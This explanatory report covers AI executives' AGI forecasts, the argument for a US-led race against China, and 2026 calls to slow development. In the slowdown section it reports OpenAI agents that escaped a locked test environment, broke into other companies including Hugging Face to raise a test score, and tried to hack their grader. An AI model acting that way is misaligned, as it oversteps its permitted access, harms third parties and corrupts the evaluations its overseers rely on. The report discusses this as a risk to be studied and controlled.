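# AI executives' predictions of imminent AGI and their effect on great-power strategy

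## What the executives have predicted, and what they mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several of the companies that build the most advanced AI are trying to make one, and since 2023 their chief executives have publicly predicted when it will arrive. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has repeatedly named 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, predicted dates around 2030 and have since moved closer to Amodei's prediction.

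Governments have reason to care whether such dates are right. A system of that kind could do the work of large numbers of scientists, programmers and military planners, and the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, each have to consider that the other might get it first. An official who expects AGI in 2027 will look at chip sales, arms talks and research budgets differently from one who doesn't expect it before 2045. The companies have also given their forecasts directly to governments. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations that gave a forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 and asked for tighter limits on chip exports. As of 6 December 2026, it is too early to judge the forecasts for 2027.

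### What the words mean

In AI, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. It can be a date, a range of years or a probability of arrival by a certain year. A short timeline puts the milestone within about three years of the forecast.

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collected eight definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Some forecasters require it to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Others define it by its effects, and require an economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

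The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although machines that reached the first milestone could presumably do all the work the second requires. Sarma and colleagues point out that part of the gap arises because full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work. But even under a single definition, rewording the question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

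An executive who predicts AGI in 2027 normally means that the first AGI system will exist then, and the company that built it would probably have it before anyone else could use it. Wide use comes later, and measurable effects on jobs or military power may come later still. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

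Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay of October 2024, gives the fullest account of what he means. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks that last days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, alone or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His forecast is partly about hardware, since the number of copies depends on how many chips the owner has.

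Hassabis defines AGI more broadly, as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, "and I mean ..." (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Fortune). He includes the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. Such a system would have to come up with conjectures worth solving, as great mathematicians do, as well as solve difficult ones. Amodei and Hassabis could therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

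Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans at almost everything. OpenAI has described it as "vastly smarter than humans" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2024), but Altman has also applied the word to less capable AI. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI able to make scientific discoveries humans could not make alone would "start to feel like" superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). Since September 2026 the White House has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

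### Amodei's dates

Amodei's forecast of August 2023 set a much lower bar than his later ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when AI would reach something like human level, and he replied that it depended on the threshold. A model that seemed, over an hour's conversation, like a generally well-educated person "could happen in two or three years", he said, unless companies or governments slowed progress for safety reasons. He put no date on the thresholds that would matter more to a government, such as AI taking over most AI research or seriously changing the economy, and said that things got "a little murky" after the first threshold.

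Amodei's essay of October 2024 set a higher bar, "powerful AI", which he wrote "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. That November he told Bloomberg that 2026 was the earliest date and not necessarily the most likely, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He could imagine obstacles that delayed it for a hundred years, but he "would certainly bet in favor of this decade". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he spoke of systems "better than almost all humans at almost everything". Windows Central quoted him as saying that he did not know whether they would arrive in 2027 and that it could take longer, though he did not think it would take "a whole bunch longer".

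Six weeks later, on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House's science office its recommendations for a national AI plan, with most of the hedges gone. Anthropic wrote in its public summary that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", citing Amodei's essay, which had given 2026 as the early end of a very wide range. The company's description of powerful AI was also slightly easier to satisfy. Anthropic required abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners, where Amodei had written "smarter than", and left out the millions of fast copies. A policymaker who read only the summary would have expected a less demanding form of powerful AI, on a more definite date, than a reader of the essay would.

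In January 2026, again at Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked Amodei whether he stood by his prediction of 2026 or 2027. He did not think it would "turn out to be that far off", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He explained that models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation of models, which do the same job better, so progress accelerates. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from end to end. He expected other parts of the loop, such as manufacturing chips and training the model, not to speed up so easily. He could see the whole process taking a few years and found it "very hard" to see how it could take longer.

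Later that month, Amodei published a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or "considerably further out". He assumed "a decent chance" of the shorter date and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which presented the essay to a Washington readership, summarized this as his strong belief that the world would face the country of geniuses "within a year or two". The version that busy readers were likely to see had again left out the later part of Amodei's range.

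Amodei gave his most exact odds in February 2026, when Patel pressed him for them in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He put 90% on a country of geniuses within ten years. His "hunch" that it would arrive within one to three years was "more like a 50/50 thing". He split the remaining 10% evenly between disruptions, such as turmoil inside several companies or an invasion of Taiwan, and the possibility that models won't master work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, since a model learns most reliably where someone can mark its answers right or wrong. He also said that AGI was not here yet. He estimated that AI coding tools were speeding up the work by perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months before.

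Patel asked why, if the date was so near, Anthropic was not buying every chip it could. Amodei answered that he was much less sure about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. He said that after the system existed, it might take another year or two, and conceivably five, for trillions of dollars in revenue to arrive, and that a company that bought computing power for the fast case could go bankrupt if it was wrong by a single year. His forecast is therefore about what a machine will be able to do, and he is not sure enough of the economic results to risk the company on them.

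By June 2026, Amodei had made his predicted date depend on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training data. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if these laws held for "only a year or two longer".

### Altman, Hassabis and the others

Altman's best-known forecast is for superintelligence. In September 2024 he wrote on his personal site, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", adding that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, reported the remark the next day. The phrase is vague enough to support very different dates. Two thousand days from the post would end in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. VentureBeat counted only one thousand, or about 2.7 years,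 which would mean mid-2027.

Altman became more confident in the following year. In February 2025 he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were "coming into view", as Barfield (2025) reported for AFP in *Startups and academics clash*. In the Die Welt interview that September, he said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that could do things humans cannot, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He thought that in another couple of years it would become "very plausible" for AI to make discoveries that humans could not make unaided. By January 2026, according to Kahn, he was saying that AI had begun to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence, while Amodei and Hassabis both said AGI had not arrived. OpenAI had set more concrete goals in October 2025, when it announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher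 by March 2028. OpenAI (September 2026) reported in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal for the intern and was still aiming for the researcher. These are one company's plans and cover only AI research, but recursive self-improvement depends on that work.

Hassabis was the cautious one on the Davos stage in January 2026. A year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he told Minton Beddoes that his timeline was about the same. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the output, while checking a predicted chemical compound may take a slow laboratory experiment. He was also unsure whether AI could complete the self-improvement loop without a human. In a separate talk that week, he said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and the gaps he named included continuous learning, learning from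 a few examples, long-term memory and planning. According to Kahn, he also said in that talk that genuine human-level AGI was "five to 10 years" away, or 2031 to 2036. That is somewhat later than even odds by 2030, and he does not seem to have reconciled the two figures.

By October, Hassabis had moved his forecast earlier. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that he expected AGI within two to three years and quoted him as "updating nearer and nearer". He still defined AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to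 *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). The word "Minimal" suggests an easier target than Hassabis's.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, is known for bold forecasts, but some of them don't include a date that can be checked. In a June 2026 video cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said that AI and robots would produce so many goods that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future". In China, the head of Baidu, a search company that also builds AI models, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away.

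The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He leaves the date open but disputes the method. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text, and LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that making them larger will not bring them to human level, Barfield reported. At Davos a year later, he said that language is the easy part. He argued that an AI that can pass the bar exam still lacks a "world model", an internal picture of cause and effect that would let it foresee the results of its own actions, and that this is why there are no domestic robots. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build such models at his own company, Kahn reported, so he too has a financial interest in the answer.

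In order of date, the statements run as follows.

| When | Who | Exact target | Date given | Stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Amodei | Seems like a well-educated person in an hour's talk | Two or three years | "Could happen" | Patel |
| Sept 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | "Possible"; may take longer | Morris |
| Oct 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | "Could"; perhaps much later | Amodei |
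| Nov 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | This decade | Would "certainly bet" on it | PYMNTS |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2027 or not much later | Unsure of the year | Windows Central |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI, shorter description | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" | Anthropic |
| Sept 2025 | Altman | Models that do things humans cannot | By 2030 | "Very surprised" otherwise | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
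| Jan 2026 | Amodei | Nobel level across many fields | 2026–27, or not "that far off" | Hard to see more than a few years | World Economic Forum |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis | All human cognitive capabilities | End of the decade | 50% | World Economic Forum |
| Jan 2026 | LeCun | Human-level AI from language models | Never | No hedge | Kahn |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | One to two years | "Decent chance"; very strong within a few years | Amodei |
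| Feb 2026 | Amodei | Country of geniuses | One to three years; ten years | About 50%; 90% | Patel |
| By June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | After one or two more years of scaling | "Likely", if the scaling laws hold | Amodei |
| June 2026 | Musk | Money stops being relevant | "At some point" | None given | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company goal, first set in October 2025 | OpenAI |
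| Oct 2026 | Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | None given | The Free Press Journal |
| Nov 2026 | Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Provisionally 65% | Digg |

### Who agrees with whom

By late 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all pointing to some time between 2027 and 2029. Amodei's earliest date has moved back a little, from 2026 in the first essay to mid-2027 or later in the statement of June 2026, so powerful AI has stayed one or two years off for most of that time. Hassabis's forecast has moved earlier, and by much more. In January he gave even odds for 2030, and nine months later he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, apparently without lowering his standard for what counts as AGI. Altman is harder to place because he keeps changing his target, but the milestones he and OpenAI name have also come nearer.

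The executives agree more closely on dates than on what will happen by then. Legg could be right about minimal AGI in 2027 even if no machine can yet do what Einstein did, which is Hassabis's standard. OpenAI could have its automated researcher in March 2028 without having a system that meets either description. The difference matters to governments because an AI that only does AI research might be the more urgent concern, since it could bring the others forward. As of January 2026, LeCun had not changed his position, and the executives' convergence doesn't refute it, because they could all be wrongly confident in the same method.

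### The strategic setting

American companies build most frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, and Chinese companies are their closest rivals. Both need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. According to Amodei, training with more compute produces a better model, and the compute available afterwards determines how many copies can work at once. Talent and data also matter, but governments can block chip shipments more easily than the spread of ideas.

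Only a few companies can make the best chips, and nearly all of them are in the United States or in places friendly to it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips for advanced AI. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them, largely in Taiwan. It needs machines sold only by ASML, a Dutch company, to print the finest circuits. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mostly from South Korea. China has its own chip designers, most importantly Huawei, but its factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which limits the quality and number of chips they can make.

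This gives Washington and its partners a way to slow a rival, and the United States has used it since October 2022 through export controls on advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The rules have changed several times since then. The same concentration is also a weakness. Amodei told Patel that an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories was one of the events that could still delay AGI by a decade.

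## The view that AGI is near and democracies must reach it first

Chip-making is concentrated in friendly countries, which gives the United States a lead over China. Some people who expect AGI soon think that keeping this lead is the most important task of American policy. They want the United States and its allies to build AGI first while holding China back. Mateusz writes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, that the view became prominent in 2024, mostly because of two long essays, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman made a shorter case in the Washington Post that July. By the end of the year, a commission that advises Congress had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Anthropic published its own version of the argument,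 with detailed policies, in May 2026.

Put together, these texts make an argument in five steps:

1. AGI will arrive within a few years.
2. Once AI can do AI research, it speeds up its own improvement.
3. A small lead therefore grows into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.
4. An authoritarian state would misuse that advantage, at home and abroad.
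5. Democracies must therefore keep the lead and deny their rivals the means to catch up.

Not everyone in this camp relies on every step. Altman's article is mostly about the last two, and Anthropic denies that either side can win permanently.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner expected AGI around 2027. He thought it would speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In his chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers, many working on weapons. They might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years.

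Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

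He even thinks whoever held such a lead could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could fire them. Better sensors would find the submarines, tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile the rival still launched. If AI improved itself very quickly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because one side would have far superhuman systems while the other had roughly human-level ones.

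Aschenbrenner did not think the American lead was safe. He argued in 2024 that China could already make adequate chips with an older manufacturing process, and that in the previous ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought China could also steal the most important algorithms because security at American AI companies was so poor, and he wanted the companies to fix their security first.

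Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. Developers might need to stop for six months, in the middle of the fastest progress, to make sure they could control what they were building. A country with a two-year lead could stop for that long and stay ahead, unlike one with a two-month lead. He dismisses a treaty during the race because a government that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting rules on safety and the spread of weapons. The safety argument is the more modest part of his case, because it would hold even if no lead could be decisive, as long as a close race makes both sides careless.

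### The entente and "democratic AI"

Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the plan, reports that RAND also uses this term and that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". In Amodei's 2024 description, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would apply pressure through military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would find it better to join than to fight. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union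 collapsed, but he presented the plan as his best guess and expected it to be very difficult.

Amodei wrote that the coalition's advantage could be temporary at first and that democracies might be able to make it durable, but he didn't explain how. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggested that a nation three years ahead of another in AI could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. With 100 million AI geniuses, the leading nation could, for example, put 10 million to work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. By then he also wanted the coalition to admit countries that were not natural allies, if they met its standards, and ideally to include the whole world.

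Amodei fears authoritarian AI because dictators now rely on people who sometimes refuse orders, and automated police and soldiers would always obey. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies second, since a government that needs only a few people to run its AI could escape the usual checks on its power. His list also includes AI companies. Aschenbrenner worries that an AI-enabled dictatorship might never end, because a perfectly obedient army would remove the risk of a coup.

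*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that Amodei's argument skips the question of whether China is aggressive abroad. A government can be brutal at home without threatening other countries, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims. The criticism is fair. Aschenbrenner does point to China's designs on Taiwan, but he admits that he doesn't know what the party intends. His better argument is that no country should have to depend on the good intentions of a rival with that much power, though this gives China an equally good reason to fear an American lead.

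Altman's article presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments. "There is no third option", he wrote, as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. He warned that authoritarian governments would use a lead in AI to force companies to hand over their users' data and to build new cyberweapons. He asked for tighter security at AI companies, many more data centres and power stations, clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. Axios (2024) reported that his models for the new institutions included the International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that oversees internet domain names.

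The two executives have since stressed different remedies. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* contrasts Altman, who wants to win by spreading American AI, with Amodei, who wants to keep chips scarce. Each remedy suits the company that proposes it. OpenAI would gain customers in friendly countries, and Anthropic would gain if only a few companies could build the best models. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because Amodei's carrot also requires spreading the technology and Altman's list includes export controls.

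### What depends on the date

The argument depends less on the date than its urgency suggests. If AGI were twenty years away, AI that could do AI research would still speed up its own improvement in 2046, and if a small lead can grow into dominance, it could do so then too. Whether it can depends on how fast AI improves after taking over the research, which is a separate question from when it takes over. Someone could expect AGI next year and slow progress afterwards, or AGI in 2046 and superintelligence within months. The fear of authoritarian misuse would also remain, although nobody can say which governments will be authoritarian in 2046 or which countries will lead in AI.

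The conclusion depends much more on the date. Trying to keep the lead makes sense if today's leader will probably still be ahead when AGI arrives. That is a reasonable assumption if AGI is two years away, but a poor one if it is twenty years away, because China might by then have built a chip industry as good as Taiwan's. The case for denying China chips is also stronger if a delay of a few years would cover the decisive period. With twenty years, governments could try to negotiate limits and work out how to verify compliance, and still have time to race if the talks failed.

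The urgency of the companies' advice depends on their predicted dates. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic said that powerful AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, and it called for more urgency about keeping democracies ahead. If the predicted date is wrong, most of the reasoning still holds, but it no longer justifies acting this year.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

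Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the competition in 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative" AI, its term here for the country of geniuses, to have arrived. In the scenario it prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a major new capability in 2028, China doesn't have something similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their software. Their lead attracts allies, who strengthen it.

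In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Chinese hackers get into more of the infrastructure that other countries depend on. Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread around the world, especially in poorer countries.

The two scenarios differ in what Washington does in 2026. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have excellent researchers but too little compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It argues that Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad, and training their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). The United States shuts off these routes and promotes exports of American AI in the first scenario, and leaves them open or sells China more chips in the second. Anthropic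 would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors.

The paper warns in its introduction that China could overtake the United States, but in its scenario Chinese models are still slightly worse. China gains power anyway because it uses its models more effectively. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a small lead grows into dominance, since the United States is a few months ahead when AI is already helping to build AI, and the balance of power still shifts towards China. Anthropic would presumably answer that the lead can't grow while China keeps copying American models.

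Anthropic is also ambivalent in the paper about what a lead can achieve. It rejects the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Yet it says that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. Even in its preferred scenario, the United States is at most two years ahead in 2028, less than the three years Amodei assumed in his comparison with medieval swordsmen.

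### Can a lead of months become lasting dominance?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a technological lead that would allow "complete world domination", as Mateusz notes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep this position indefinitely. To dominate a nuclear power, the holder would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. Aschenbrenner's sensors, drones and interceptors are meant to meet these conditions, but they would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy several cities. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treat it as an open question whether AGI would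 change the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors access to destructive weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object to this step in *Against racing to AGI*. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Supporters of a race seem to think that at some level AI dominates everything weaker, including AI one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more plausible that dominance depends on the size of the gap. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so getting to AGI first would not be enough.

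A large lead may be hard to build. If extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, following is easier than leading, and the follower can also learn from the leader's models by distillation. A rival could steal a model too. On a scale of security from one to five, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at two or three, while only level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A government that feared permanent defeat might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Armies also need large numbers of weapons, which better software can't supply without factories. Aschenbrenner, too, expects theft and strong incentives to strike first, but he thinks the United States can protect its lead if it acts in time.

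The record so far supports the sceptics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. The United States also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, and still did not open a lasting gap in capability. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". It blames smuggling and distillation for the lead being so small. It may be right, but no one will know until the United States has blocked both for long enough to see whether the gap widens.

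The best reply is that the past is a poor guide, because AI has only recently begun to contribute much to AI research. *Demonstrating Restraint* concedes that compounding effects could turn a small lead into a much larger one. Suppose a country is six months ahead when AI takes over the research, and progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that used to take five years. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scale, a gap of one level could become a gap of ten.

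This shows how a small lead could become large, but not that it would last. If the rival's progress speeds up in the same way six months later, it will reach each new level six months after the leader. The leader would have to use its advantage within those six months, or have so much more compute that its rival could never keep pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this missing step as a possible "phase change", after which the leader could hold its advantage indefinitely, but nobody knows whether such a point exists.

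Six months is also a short time in which to dominate a great power. Anthropic argues that a government could put new AI capabilities into the field in weeks. This is plausible for hacking, since finding weaknesses in software requires little more than the model. But missile defences and large fleets of drones have to be manufactured, and Amodei expects even the revenue from a "country of geniuses" to lag behind the technology. A quick victory would therefore have to come mostly from cyberattacks, and those attacks would have to disable the rival's nuclear forces.

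Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the reply differently, arguing that if AI improved that fast, its makers would be more likely to lose control of it, and then no country would have the advantage. That is a reason to fear very rapid self-improvement, but it doesn't show that a rival could catch up. Aschenbrenner would say that this danger is why the United States needs a lead, so that it has time to pause. But a pause uses up the lead, and the six months he suggests could consume most or all of the lead that Anthropic estimated in May. Amodei has himself since called for a slowdown.

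Even a very large advantage may not bring control. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the political results it wanted. Aschenbrenner cites the destruction of the Iraqi army in 100 hours in 1991 to show how decisive technology can be, but shaping Iraq's politics after the 2003 invasion proved far harder. The entente could succeed without domination, since a coalition that was merely stronger could still deter attacks and bargain from a good position. But that smaller advantage justifies taking fewer risks to get it. Losing the race is also much less frightening if the loser can catch up later, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note.

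They use a simple game to show how this affects the decision. Two states each choose whether to race, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for one of them. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome for one state | As supporters of a race see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the other doesn't | 4 | 4 | 3 |
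| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The other races and it doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last column, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains if its rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still choose to race. To defeat the case for racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need their claim that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the United States is not guaranteed to win,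 and provoking a race and then losing it would be the worst outcome by the standards of those who favor racing.

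## The view that near AGI calls for a slowdown or mutual restraint

The argument for racing rests on the claims that AGI is only a few years away and that AI will then speed up its own improvement. Supporters of a race expect this recursive self-improvement to turn a small lead into dominance. In 2026 many of the people who build AI accepted both claims but favored a slowdown, because they expected self-improvement to leave developers too little time to learn how to control AI, and a country that can't control its AI gains little by having it first. The best-known convert is Amodei, who had done as much as anyone to make the case for racing.

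### The companies ask for a brake

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successor was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

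Anthropic did not offer to pause alone. It said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that was missing. Downes (2026) quotes the remark in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. They broke into at least two other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, Axios reported.

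That month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not specify when to use those controls, which presumably made the statement easier to sign. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

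By September some of the signatories wanted to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted that he had resigned from Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views when Smith (2026) reproduced it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

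### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. It gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

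The incident shows that agents can behave this way, and Amodei wrote that milder cases had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. But the incident doesn't establish how soon agents could do great harm. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months depends on the same expectation of rapid progress as his dates for powerful AI.

When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack. Studying the risks with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

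One argument for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI would slow them too. Amodei answers that the systems are now advanced enough. His case for a slowdown therefore depends on models being strong enough for researchers to learn from but still too weak to do catastrophic harm. He thinks this is true now but won't be for long. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 could accept his reasoning and still see no need to slow down yet.

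His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company follows its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
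3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

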